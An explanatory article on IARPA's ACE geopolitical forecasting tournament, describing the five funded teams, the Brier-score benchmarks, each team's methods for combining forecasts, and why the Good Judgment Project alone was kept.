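# The five research teams in IARPA's ACE forecasting tournament and why four were dropped

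## What IARPA asked for and the five teams it funded

Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) was a research program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agency that funds research for the US intelligence community. It is best known for its forecasting tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA paid five teams to recruit volunteers, ask them the same questions about world events, and combine their answers into one probability per question. After two seasons, IARPA dropped four of the teams and kept the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers.

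The program's name comes from the agencies' vocabulary. An "estimate" is a forecast, and a "contingent estimate" is a forecast of what will follow if some other event or action comes first. *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* (Matheny, 2010), a briefing for prospective bidders, described the usual estimate as a qualitative judgment by one analyst or a small group, generally with no figure for how much analysts disagreed. Research had already found a simple way to improve forecasts by asking many people separately and averaging their numbers. Prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast, also did well. IARPA wanted to know whether anyone could beat both methods by a wide margin, for instance by weighting forecasters' judgments according to their past accuracy or style of thinking.

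### The task

IARPA published its call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), on 30 June 2010. The agency planned to give every team the same forecasting questions, about 100 a year. Teams could nominate questions, but the program manager chose which ones to assign.

Every question had a deadline and a checkable answer. *Characterizing and Aggregating Agent Estimates*, by Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues, gives the sample question "Will Bashar al-Assad remain President of Syria through 31 January 2012?" Another question asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012, and forecasters divided 100% among Putin, Medvedev and neither. The long list in *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, also includes questions on Italian default, the price of gold on a given morning and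 Serbia's candidacy for the European Union. Some questions were conditional. One asked whether the International Monetary Fund would announce sanctions on Argentina if it first announced that Argentina had failed to supply adequate growth and inflation data.

The first questions opened on 1 September 2011. They stayed open for between one and 549 days, with an average of 114. There were soon more questions than planned. Moore and colleagues count 102 in the first season, 172 in the second and 233 in the third, though these totals include branches of conditional questions whose conditions were never met.

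Volunteers could revise their forecasts while a question was open, so the teams had to keep updating theirs. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, the teams sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator every day.

### The Brier score and the government benchmark

The evaluator used the Brier score, which IARPA's call lists under the name "mean quadratic score". For each possible answer, take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if that answer came true or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Then add up the squares:

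B = Σ (forecast − outcome)²

On a yes/no question, the score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a forecast that was certain and wrong. Moore and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts 80% on an event that does not happen. The "yes" answer contributes 0.8² and the "no" answer another 0.8², for a total of 1.28. A 95% forecast would have scored about 1.80. Had the event happened, the 80% forecast would have scored 0.08. A 50% forecast scores 0.50 whether or not the event happens.

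Some accounts, including *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), describe the score as a single squared difference. This halves every score on yes/no questions but doesn't change the percentage difference between two teams.

Waiting for the news to settle a question also hurt a team's score, because the evaluator averaged its accuracy on each question from the day the question went out to the day it expired. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event does happen. A team that stays at 50% for the first 50 days and then moves to 90% averages 0.26, which is worse than the 0.02 scored by a team at 90% from the first day.

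A raw Brier score reveals little by itself, because it depends on how hard the questions were. IARPA dealt with this by measuring every team against a government benchmark. Its test and evaluation team was to recruit a separate group of forecasters, give them the same kind of task and take the plain average of their answers, with every person counting equally. (The technical name is an unweighted linear opinion pool, or ULinOP.) The yearly targets were percentage reductions in error relative to that average. If the benchmark scored 0.40, they worked out as follows:

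| Year | Required improvement | Score needed if the benchmark is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 4 | more than 50% | below 0.20 |

IARPA had considered a longer program with steeper targets. Matheny's briefing, six weeks before the call, described a five-year program with a 65% target in the fourth year and a first year in which teams would choose their own questions. The final version gave all the teams the same questions from the first season, which is why their scores can be compared. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, remembered the targets as 20, 30, 40 and 50%, but the call is the more reliable source.

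It is less clear who the benchmark forecasters were. Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* mentions that IARPA hired a consulting firm to run the control group, but does not name the firm. The forecasters may have been the Forecasting World Events panel, which ACE sponsored and the non-profit MITRE Corporation managed. The Counter-deception Blog's *Forecasting World Events* (2011) carried the panel's call for volunteers in March 2011. The panel was open to any adult US citizen and would run from 2011 through 2013. The sponsor and dates fit, but the notice contains nothing about a benchmark or competing teams, so the identification remains a guess.

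### The rules that shaped the contest

Each team had to recruit its own volunteers, who had to agree not to take part in any other ACE study. IARPA required this because it could not tell the teams' performance apart if the same people were forecasting for several of them. But with separate pools, a gap between two teams' scores, or between a team's score and the benchmark, can come from a better method of combining forecasts or from better forecasters, and the scores alone cannot show which. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) make this distinction in *The Good Judgment Project*, where they plot one plain average from "our better pool of forecasters" next to another from a pool they call less good or less involved.

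IARPA anticipated part of this problem. It wanted methods that would work on its own analysts, so it required bidders to explain how their volunteers could be considered broadly representative of those analysts. It also warned that a method that depended critically on one set of recruits would probably not work inside the agencies.

The agency also ruled out paying for accuracy. Rewards had to be non-monetary and of negligible value, such as certificates, medals and pins. Teams could compensate people for their time, but only minimally and at a uniform rate. Moore and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project paid a flat $250 to anyone who answered at least 30 questions in a season, plus $100 to those who came back for a second season. Top forecasters competed for places on a public leaderboard rather than for money. Prediction markets inside the tournament therefore could not pay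 cash winnings. Tetlock conceded that the project had not shown that its best forecasters could reliably beat deep, liquid real-money markets.

IARPA did not accept plain averages or conventional prediction markets as entries. They were the methods to beat, and IARPA did not want to fund them again. The exclusion evidently still allowed markets with a new design or in a supporting role, since George Mason built its entry around a market and the Good Judgment Project ran a play-money market as one arm of its experiments.

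Besides accuracy, IARPA planned to test how well ordinary users understood the teams' displays of their forecasts. Users were to average at least 85% on tests of comprehension and practical tasks in the second year, and 95% in the third.

Each award covered a base year, with three option years that IARPA could grant or withhold one at a time. Renewal depended on performance, program priorities and available money, and was "at the sole discretion of the Government". To be renewed, a team had to show significant progress and to have "correctly understood and contributed to the overarching goals of the Program". IARPA would not renew teams that offered "only minor enhancements to the current state of the art".

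This wording did not require IARPA to drop a team that missed a target, or guarantee another year to a team that met one. The teams may have interpreted it more strictly. According to *Crowd mentality*, a UC Irvine article about one of the teams, the researchers "must meet yearly goals" to keep their support.

### The five teams

IARPA's program page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, lists five prime contractors, which held the contracts and had partners working under them. Most of the partners in the table come from the teams' own announcements, published by the Good Judgment Project (2012), George Mason University (2011), UC Irvine (for the Applied Research Associates team) and Draper. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* adds the institutions that later joined the Good Judgment Project. For Jacobs, the table gives the affiliations of co-authors on the paper by Parunak and colleagues,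 which are weaker evidence of a formal partnership.

| Prime contractor | Project | Partners or collaborators |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Good Judgment Project | University of Pennsylvania; later Rice University, Hebrew University and others |
| George Mason University | DAGGRE | University of Melbourne, James Madison University, Mercyhurst College, Defence Research and Development Canada, nemoSibi, KaDSCi |
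| Applied Research Associates | ACES (public site: Forecasting ACE) | UC Irvine, Maryland, Michigan, Ohio State, Fordham, Wake Forest, Wichita State |
| Draper Laboratory | SPADE | MIT, University of Illinois, Mercyhurst College, the consulting firm MRAC |
| Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group | INFORMED | Co-authors at the University of Michigan, Loyola University Chicago and SRI |

The Good Judgment Project was based at Berkeley and Penn, and Berkeley held the contract. It ran randomised trials of training, teamwork and markets with its volunteers. Charles Twardy and Kathryn Laskey led DAGGRE at George Mason, where volunteers traded on questions in a prediction market.

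Applied Research Associates is a private company. Its academic partners at UC Irvine, including the cognitive scientists Mark Steyvers and Michael Lee, built statistical models meant to identify the real experts in a crowd. Draper, a research laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called its project the System for Prediction, Aggregation, Display, and Elicitation and built on a scoring method by the MIT economist Drazen Prelec. INFORMED belonged to a group in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that studied complex systems. The group recruited under the name Jacobs Technology and spelled out the acronym as "INterrelated FOrecasts Reflecting Models behind Experts' Decisions". Its researchers compared weighted averages with a form of voting.

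George Mason said its contract was worth $2.2 million at first and would be worth nearly $8.2 million if IARPA funded all four years. Almost three quarters of the total depended on the option years. IARPA had hoped to start in the autumn of 2010, but UC Irvine says its team's funding began in May 2011.

Popular accounts often list different teams. *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* (Collins, 2016) names George Mason and "teams from MIT and the University of Michigan" as the Good Judgment Project's competitors. The person who started the forum thread *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?* had identified four schools but could not tell whether Michigan and MIT had fielded "2 teams or a joint team". Neither university held a contract, though MIT took part through Prelec, as a partner in Draper's team.

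"Michigan" is harder to identify because it could refer to either of two teams. The University of Michigan was a partner of Applied Research Associates, but Scott Page, also of that university, wrote with the INFORMED researchers about forecasts from the INFORMED site, and the Jacobs group itself had its offices in Ann Arbor. Mercyhurst College is also linked to two teams, George Mason and Draper. IARPA's ban on sharing applied to volunteers but evidently not to institutions.

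Academics worked on all five teams, but only two of the contracts went to universities, Berkeley and George Mason. The other three went to two companies and an independent laboratory. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) is therefore also wrong to call the teams "university-based", as is Luckbox to call them "university-led".

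## Reanalysis of collected forecasts by the Applied Research Associates, Draper and Jacobs teams

Applied Research Associates, Draper and Jacobs each collected probabilities from volunteers through a website, waited for questions to close, and then searched the stored forecasts for a formula that would have beaten the plain average. All three reported finding one. The reliability of these gains depends largely on whether the researchers tuned the formula on the same outcomes they used to test it, as they did in some cases.

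### What the volunteers had to do

Applied Research Associates opened its site, Forecasting ACE, on 15 July 2011. According to Route Fifty's *Intell site tests crowdsourcing's ability to predict future*, the site told visitors that the team would test many ideas and did not yet know which would work best. Volunteers first rated their own knowledge of fields such as politics, business and military affairs. They then chose questions, said whether each event would happen, and set a probability with a slider. Because volunteers could answer whichever questions they liked, the data were sparse. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, count about ten answers per person across 104 questions, and 90% of forecasters did not revise their answers.

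Draper asked its volunteers for a yes or no answer, a probability, a guess at what other participants would predict, and an estimate of how their own forecast would change if they had everyone else's knowledge. People who say it wouldn't change are implying that they already know enough. In *Wanted: Elite Crowds*, a summary of a November 2012 symposium, Robin Hanson of the rival George Mason team reported that this last question works better than asking people how confident they are. Draper also looked for experts through think tanks, topical blogs and universities. Of its 1,691 participants, 88% had finished college and more than half held advanced degrees.

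INFORMED, the Jacobs project, had only about 165 forecasters in its main published test. They divided 100% among the possible answers to each question. The project's full name referred to the "models behind experts' decisions", but Van Parunak, the group's lead author, had described drawing judgments out of people as "not our forte" in slides seeking partners for the program, which he presented as chief scientist of the Vector Research Center. His own field was simulation. In *Swarming Estimation of Realistic Mental Models* (2013), he and his colleagues tried to infer each person's model from how that person's forecasts changed over time. They could not distinguish some volunteers' changes from random guessing.

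### Finding the people who know

In *A Wisdom of the Crowd Approach to Forecasting* (2011), Turner and Steyvers, UC Irvine researchers on the Applied Research Associates team, assumed that each question has a hidden probability, which represents what the crowd collectively knows. A volunteer's answer is that probability plus a bias and some random scatter, and the amount of scatter varies by question. In one version of the model, the bias is specific to the question, so everyone overrates the same event. In the other, it is specific to the person, who might habitually answer ten points too high. Both versions estimate the probabilities, biases and amounts of scatter together, using the answers and the outcomes of questions that have closed.

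The data covered one month, 817 volunteers and 51 questions, of which 18 had closed. Compared with the plain average, the first version lowered the Brier score by 4.7% and the second by 9.6%. But as the paper describes the procedure, Turner and Steyvers used the outcomes of the 18 closed questions in the models and then scored the models on those same questions, while the plain average didn't use the outcomes. The two percentages therefore show how well the models fitted known answers and can't count as forecasting gains.

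Budescu and Chen used a simpler method to test whether the crowd did better with a given person in it or without. They scored the crowd's average forecast on a closed question, removed one person, and scored it again. The person's contribution was the difference between the two scores, averaged over all the questions that person answered. They calculated each score as 100 minus 50 times the Brier score, so higher scores are better and 100 is perfect.

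Suppose three people give probabilities of 90%, 40% and 20% for an event that happens. Their average is 50%, which scores 75. Removing the first person lowers the average to 30% and the score to 51, so that person's contribution is +24. Removing the third instead raises the average to 65% and the score to 87.75, so that person's contribution is −12.75. For new questions, the formula uses only the forecasts of people with positive contributions and gives larger contributors more weight.

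The method does not rely on past accuracy alone because forecasters share much of their information and tend to be right or wrong together. A good record may show only that someone answered easy questions, whereas forecasters have a high contribution only if they were right when others were wrong.

Budescu and Chen tested the idea by forecasting each of the 104 questions with weights based on the other 103, using data from 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. The last column of the table shows their scores converted back to the tournament's scale.

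| How they combined the forecasts | Mean score (100 is best) | Equivalent Brier score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.26 | 0.235 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 86.46 | 0.271 |
| All 420, equal weights | 83.73 | 0.325 |
| Top 220 by past accuracy, weighted by accuracy | 80.07 | 0.399 |
| All 420, weighted by past accuracy | 77.35 | 0.453 |

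The full formula cut the error by 28%, and more than half of that reduction came from excluding some volunteers. Weighting by past accuracy did worse than weighting everyone equally. Volunteers' self-ratings, education and forecasting experience correlated only weakly with their contribution.

Leaving out one question at a time still allows later questions to inform forecasts of earlier ones. Budescu and Chen avoided this with 90 further questions, posted between January and April 2012, by setting the weights only from questions that had already closed. The formula beat the equal-weight average on 71 of the 90. They report an overall improvement of 39%, but by the measure they used in the first test, their mean scores of 87.90 for the formula and 83.56 for the average give an improvement of only 26%. Even the lower figure is the best evidence that any of the three teams produced, because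 no outcome could affect the weights before the team scored the forecast.

On the 16 economic questions in the later set, however, the method did worse than the equal-weight average. When Budescu and Chen tried it on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, it improved inflation forecasts by about 7%, but on economic growth neither it nor the equal-weight average beat spreading the probability evenly over all the categories. After the team ended, Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016), including Mellers and Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project, applied the method to several years of tournament results.

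Draper had a method, from Prelec, for looking for knowledge without waiting for a track record. It used the volunteers' guesses about one another's forecasts. Suppose 100 people forecast whether a coalition government will fall by June. Thirty-five have heard that a small party has decided to leave, and they say yes. The other 65 say no and expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The 35 know that their news has not spread, so they also expect most people to say no. On average, the participants predict that 15% will say yes, but 35% do. Because "yes" is more popular than the participants expected, Prelec's method selects it even though the majority says no.

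Prelec's idea depends on an informed minority. If no forecaster has special knowledge, as may well be the case on many questions about world events, the gap between predicted and actual answers is noise. Draper's two published formulas, described below, use only the forecasts themselves, so their results do not test Prelec's idea.

### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

Averaged probabilities tend to be too cautious. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes one cause, which is that forecasts near either end of the scale have more room for error in one direction than the other. Someone who should say 95% can be 30 points too low but at most five points too high, so random error pulls the average towards the middle.

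Another cause is that people hold different pieces of the evidence. The Jacobs team gave an example in the 2013 paper by Parunak and colleagues, which acknowledges IARPA contract D11PC20060. Five factors decide an outcome. Each is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, and the outcome is good if at least three are favorable. Three forecasters see one factor each. Two of them see a favorable factor and correctly calculate an 11/16 (69%) chance of a good outcome. The third sees an unfavorable one and correctly calculates 5/16 (31%). Someone who knew all three factors would put the chance at 75%, because at least one of the remaining two would have to be favorable. The plain average of the three forecasts is 56%, and no weighted average can exceed 69%.

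The usual remedy is extremizing, which moves an averaged probability closer to 0 or 1. A common formula raises the odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

An average of 0.70 has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising those odds to the power 2.5 gives about 8.3, which is a probability of 0.89. The same calculation lowers 0.30 to 0.11 and leaves 0.50 unchanged. This adjustment, called extremizing, makes the forecast worse if the average is on the wrong side of 0.50. The Good Judgment Project's algorithm included a step of this kind, and each of the three teams arrived at a related method.

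The Jacobs version gave each forecaster one vote for the answer they thought most likely and used each answer's share of the votes as its probability. If five people give an event 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 45%, their average is 59%, but four of the five votes are for "yes", so the vote gives 80%. The team could also weight votes by factors such as past accuracy, how recent the forecast was, and experience in intelligence analysis, but it weighted them equally in the published comparison.

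Parunak and colleagues combined the forecasts once a day on 99 questions, producing 7,038 combined forecasts. Voting almost always gave a more extreme forecast than averaging. Eight times, the result was more extreme than every individual forecast, and each time it favored the right answer. Since voting picked the wrong answer 26% of the time overall, the researchers put the chance of getting all eight right by luck at about one in ten. That is weak evidence, and weaker still if some of the eight came from the same question on successive days. When voting and averaging favored different answers, which happened 12% of the time, each was right half the time, so voting made the forecasts more extreme without choosing better answers.

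*A Sequential Procedure for Aggregation of Expert Judgment Forecasts* (2012), by Irvine, Prakash and colleagues on the Draper team, borrows a statistical test that checks the evidence each time a new observation arrives. The procedure takes everyone's latest forecast, counts how many lean towards each outcome, and turns the counts into a running statistic. When the statistic crosses one of two thresholds, which depend on the error rates the researchers will tolerate, the combined forecast jumps to 0 or 1. The forecast can also move back. On the question of whether Italy would restructure or default on its debt by the end of 2011, the statistic crossed a threshold and then dropped back. Such tests normally assume independent observations, which is a weakness here because forecasts from people who have read the same news story are not independent.

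The procedure had a mean Brier score of 0.171 on 72 first-year questions and beat the plain average on the vast majority of them. Irvine and colleagues chart the advantage for each question but give no mean score for the plain average. They then capped forecasts so that the most confident were 0.15 or 0.85 instead of 0 or 1, and the score improved to 0.154.

Let q be the share of confident calls that turn out wrong. Without a cap, a right call scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2, for an average of 2q. With the cap, a right call scores 2 × 0.15² = 0.045 and a wrong one 2 × 0.85² = 1.445, for an average of 0.045 + 1.4q. The capped average is lower, and therefore better, when more than 7.5% of the confident calls are wrong. If 5% are wrong, the cap raises the average from 0.100 to 0.115. If 15% are wrong, it lowers the average from 0.300 to 0.255.

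The ideal cap equals q, which nobody can know until the questions have closed. Draper's researchers tried a range of caps on the 72 questions, picked the best, and reported its score on the same 72. Having no cap was one of the options, so the best cap could not score worse than no cap on those questions. The reported 0.154 therefore probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is, though the effect may be small because only one number was tuned.

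### Betting that nothing will change

Applied Research Associates' answer to cautious averages had a second adjustable part. Its correction multiplies the odds by a constant δ after raising them to a power γ:

new odds = δ × (old odds)ᵞ

The power works as in extremizing, while δ shifts every forecast up or down. The team estimated both from 1,401 volunteers' answers to 176 closed questions of the form "will X happen by date Y?" It split the questions at random into ten groups and forecast each group with values estimated from the other nine. Correcting the plain average reduced the error by 21.9%. Correcting each person's forecast first, then averaging the logarithms of the odds, reduced it by 26.7% and was more accurate than the plain average on 86% of the questions. Using a separate correction for each person reduced the error by 28.2%, but was less accurate than using the same correction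 for everyone on 131 of the 176 questions. Hanson listed averaging in log-odds first among the lessons of the program.

With the 26.7% version, the typical estimates were a γ of about 1.16 and a δ of about 0.50. These turn an individual forecast of 30% into 16%, and one of 70% into 57%. The second change moves the forecast toward 50%, which is the opposite of extremizing. The volunteers had given probabilities that were too high for events that mostly did not happen, and much of the improvement came from lowering their forecasts.

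Draper exploited the same tendency more directly. A person who gives an event a 60% chance with 100 days to go, and never returns to the site, is still on record at 60% with 25 days to go. Irvine and Regan, in *Temporal Perceptions and Heuristic Adjustments In Short-term Forecasts* (2014), lowered such forecasts automatically. Their linear rule shrinks the probability in proportion to the time left, here to 15%. A second rule assumes that the event is equally likely to strike on any day:

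p′ = 1 − (1 − p)^(days left now / days left when the person forecast)

That gives about 20%. Irvine and Regan chart the results on 33 questions from the first year. Both rules generally helped when the event did not occur, but did badly on the three questions where it did. The second rule's gains and losses were both slightly smaller. Irvine and Regan acknowledge that their method always moves forecasts towards the status quo, whatever the evidence.

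The Jacobs vote had the same problem. Whenever it was both bold and inaccurate, the event had happened before the question's deadline. Most volunteers had seen no reason to revise their forecasts, and voting combined these unrevised forecasts into a confident one.

Leaning towards "no" is a good forecasting rule as long as most questions ask about events that don't happen. The gains should carry over to the next season if its questions have the same mix, but otherwise the correction could make forecasts worse. Testing on randomly chosen groups from the same 176 questions can't reveal that problem.

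### How far the gains carry

Reanalysis applies both formulas to the same forecasts, made by the same people on the same days, so the forecasters can't be the reason one formula scores better. Comparisons between the teams' tournament scores lack this control.

But each of these studies measured improvement against the team's own average, not the government benchmark. Suppose the benchmark scores 0.40 and a team with a weaker crowd has a plain average of 0.45. A formula that cuts the error by 28% brings the team to 0.324, which is 19% better than the benchmark and just misses the first-year target of 20%. With a stronger crowd whose plain average is 0.35, the same formula reaches 0.252, a 37% improvement on the benchmark and enough to meet even the second-year target.

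Forecasting ACE began collecting answers nearly seven weeks before the tournament's first questions opened, and it also posted questions on sports and entertainment, so its test sets overlapped only partly with the questions that counted for IARPA.

Researchers also can't tell from stored forecasts whether the volunteers would have done better with training, in teams or in a market. To find that out, they have to change the conditions for some forecasters while the questions are still open.

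## Live tests in George Mason's prediction market and the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials

George Mason's DAGGRE team and the Good Judgment Project both changed how volunteers forecast while the questions were still open. Only the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to different ways of working, which makes its results much easier to interpret.

### A market that always quotes a price

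In an ordinary market, nobody can buy until someone else wants to sell. With 100 questions and a few hundred traders, many questions would go for days without a trade. Robin Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade. A DAGGRE user looked at the current probability of an event and changed it to a number they thought was better. The change was a bet, and it paid by a logarithmic rule, which Sun, Laskey and colleagues (2014) set out in *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*:

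points won or lost = b × ln(new probability / old probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred, and b sets the size of the stakes. With b at 100 points, a user who moves an event's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 wins 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), or about 34 points, if it happens. If it doesn't, the user loses about 51 points, because the probability of "no" went from 0.5 to 0.3.

The rule rewards traders for moving the price to the probability they believe. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.6 can expect to gain about 2 points by moving the price to 0.6, but to lose slightly by moving it to 0.7.

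It also limits what the market's sponsor can lose. Suppose a second user lowers the price from 0.7 to 0.6 and the event happens. That user loses 15 points, so the two users together have won 18 (after rounding), the same as one user would have won by moving the price straight from 0.5 to 0.6. The sponsor's loss depends only on the overall price movement, and on a yes/no question that starts at 0.5 it can never exceed 69 points, however many people trade.

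### Bets on one event given another

DAGGRE's main novelty was that users could also bet on combinations of events. Hanson's blog post *Combo Markets, Live!* gave the example of two questions, whether foreign armies would soon fight in Syria (A) and whether Syria would use chemical or biological weapons (B). A user who thought B would make A more likely could assume B and then raise the chance of A.

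Suppose B has a probability of 0.4, and A has a probability of 0.5 if B happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. The user raises the 0.5 to 0.7. The overall chance of A changes as follows:

Before: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32

After: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

With b still at 100, the user wins 34 points if both events happen and loses 51 if only B does. If B doesn't happen, the user neither wins nor loses points. The probability of B stays at 0.4, but the probability of B given A rises from 0.625 to 0.70. If another user later raises the probability of B to 0.6, the probability of A rises to 0.50, even though nobody has edited it directly.

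Hanson wrote that other combination markets allowed inconsistencies between related prices, often large ones. Clever traders can profit from these at the sponsor's expense without knowing anything about the events.

Keeping every price consistent is hard because 100 yes/no questions have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of answers. DAGGRE avoided listing them all by placing directly related questions in small, overlapping groups and storing a table of probabilities for each group. If A and B are in one group and B and C in another, then:

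P(A, B, C) = P(A, B) × P(B, C) / P(B)

When an edit in the first group changes the chance of B, the program updates the second group to match, then any group that overlaps with the second, and so on through the network. It uses the same structure to find each user's worst possible result, because no user may end up with a negative balance.

This only works while the groups stay small. The slides *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, by Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, give DAGGRE's network a "treewidth" of about 5, so the largest group held about six questions. Users could make a conditional bet only if the questions were in the same group.

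### How much DAGGRE tested the idea

DAGGRE ran from September 2011 to May 2013. It had about 300 users a month and about 100 questions open at a time. It gave out $3,000 a month in gift cards, in proportion to users' activity. IARPA did not allow payment for accuracy, so the incentive to be right was a place on the leaderboard. One reader of Hanson's post complained that the site was "rewarding mere activity with real money".

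For the first year, users could edit only one question at a time. When Hanson announced combination trading, he mentioned the US regulator's crackdown on the betting site Intrade and combination bets on "the last election", so the announcement probably dates from late 2012. He added that the feature had been available a month earlier, but was slow and buggy. Combination trading was therefore unavailable for the whole first season and several months of the second, and DAGGRE's scores from that period come from a market without it.

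The team posted Brier scores on its blog as questions closed, but its technical work concentrated on computing. Sun and colleagues, for instance, timed two ways of calculating users' balances and did not measure forecasting accuracy. The team could not tell from scores for the whole site what the combinations added unless some users traded the same questions without them. The market also started with most questions priced as unrelated, so the network could do no better than separate markets until users made conditional bets.

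### Training and teamwork

The Good Judgment Project did have comparison groups. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project began the first season with 2,246 volunteers. It put 653 of them in prediction markets and asked the other 1,593 to state probabilities. It randomly assigned those 1,593 to nine conditions of about 177 people each, and each condition paired one of three kinds of training with one of three ways of working.

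Some volunteers had no training, while others spent about 45 minutes on a module about either imagining a wider range of possible futures or reasoning about probability. Volunteers in the probability module learned to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. This module worked better than the other, so the project kept it for the second season.

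Volunteers worked alone, worked alone but could see other people's forecasts, or worked in online teams of up to 25 who could share news and criticize one another's reasoning. Seeing other people's forecasts helped, but being in a team helped more. The second season compared only working alone with working in teams of up to 15, with slightly more than 200 people in each combination of training and teamwork.

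The table gives average Brier scores for individual volunteers, grouped by when they made their forecasts. It covers only questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Season and condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 1: alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1: team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
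| 1: team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 2: alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 2: alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 2: team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 2: team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 2: superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training reduced the error of people working alone by 10% in the first season and 8% in the second. Teamwork without training reduced error by about 18% in both seasons, and teamwork with training reduced it by 25% in the first and 28% in the second. Part of the teamwork effect may come from extra instruction, because the project also taught team members how to explain their forecasts and give useful criticism.

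The benefit of training was less consistent in the second season. Trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week and no better in the last. Some of the "untrained" volunteers had taken the other module a year earlier, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

Training and teamwork could also make forecasts worse on individual questions. One question was whether there would be a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without a clash. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

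All of these scores are for individuals. Combining many forecasts already cancels some individual errors, so a 10% improvement in the typical volunteer's score might not improve the project's official forecast by 10%.

### The dispute over choice and timing

Volunteers decided which questions to answer and when, and both decisions affect a Brier score. In the first season, untrained people working alone scored 0.44 in a question's first week and 0.31 in its last. Someone who waits can therefore look better than an equally good forecaster who answers early. Working in a team rather than alone also led people to attempt fewer questions, as did training in the first season.

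Mellers and colleagues had tried to deal with this by comparing volunteers' scores with other scores on the same question, so that choosing easy questions would not help. They also found that both benefits remained after they allowed for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of updates.

*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion from the same data. Hauenstein and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability from their pattern of answers. When they added variables for influences other than ability, the benefits of training and teamwork shrank substantially or disappeared, and in some cases reversed. They also found that traits linked to strategic answering separated superforecasters from everyone else, which makes it hard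 to tell what their success came from.

Mellers replied in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that the skills accurate forecasters must have include choosing questions and timing forecasts well. She proposed a joint study with her critics in which all participants would answer the same questions in the same period, with training and teamwork varied as before. The Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School lists the study as a funded proposal but gives no results.

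Forecasters were randomly assigned to training and teams, so training and teamwork very probably did improve the measured scores. It is still unresolved whether they improved people's judgment or changed what people answered and when. A model that adjusts for behavior the training itself changed can remove part of the training's real effect.

Whether updating forecasts regularly counts as ability matters less for the tournament than for psychology. IARPA scored forecasts daily, so volunteers who kept updating helped their team either way. Avoiding hard questions did not help the team, because the project still had to submit forecasts on them.

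### The top 2%

After the first season, the project took the five best performers from each of its 12 conditions, including the market conditions, and put these 60 "superforecasters" in five teams of 12. In the second season, they beat the trained teams by 32% in the middle two weeks and by 56% in the last. If they had merely been lucky in the first season, their results should have fallen back towards the average.

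This comparison was not a randomised trial of elite teams. The superforecasters had better past records than other volunteers, and they also did far more work. They answered an average of 95 questions, against 61 for people in regular teams, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6. To separate the effect of the elite teams from that of their members, the project would have had to leave some top performers in ordinary teams.

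Later data suggest that much of the advantage came from selecting the right people. In the fourth season, the project also ran a market only for superforecasters, who traded as individuals. Of its 122 traders, 82 had spent the previous season in ordinary markets rather than elite teams. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found that this market's prices had 20% less error than those of a market with 404 regular traders. Elite teams improved on regular teams by a similar 23%.

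Good forecasters were also fairly easy to recognize from their records. Among people who never reached the top 2%, rankings in one season correlated with rankings in the next at 0.38 when they stated probabilities, but only 0.20 when they traded. A single large bet can decide a trader's ranking, so luck affects rankings more in a market.

### The official forecast

The project's algorithm dropped older forecasts and averaged the rest, giving more weight to people who had good records and to people who updated often. It then extremized the average, moving it closer to 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer.

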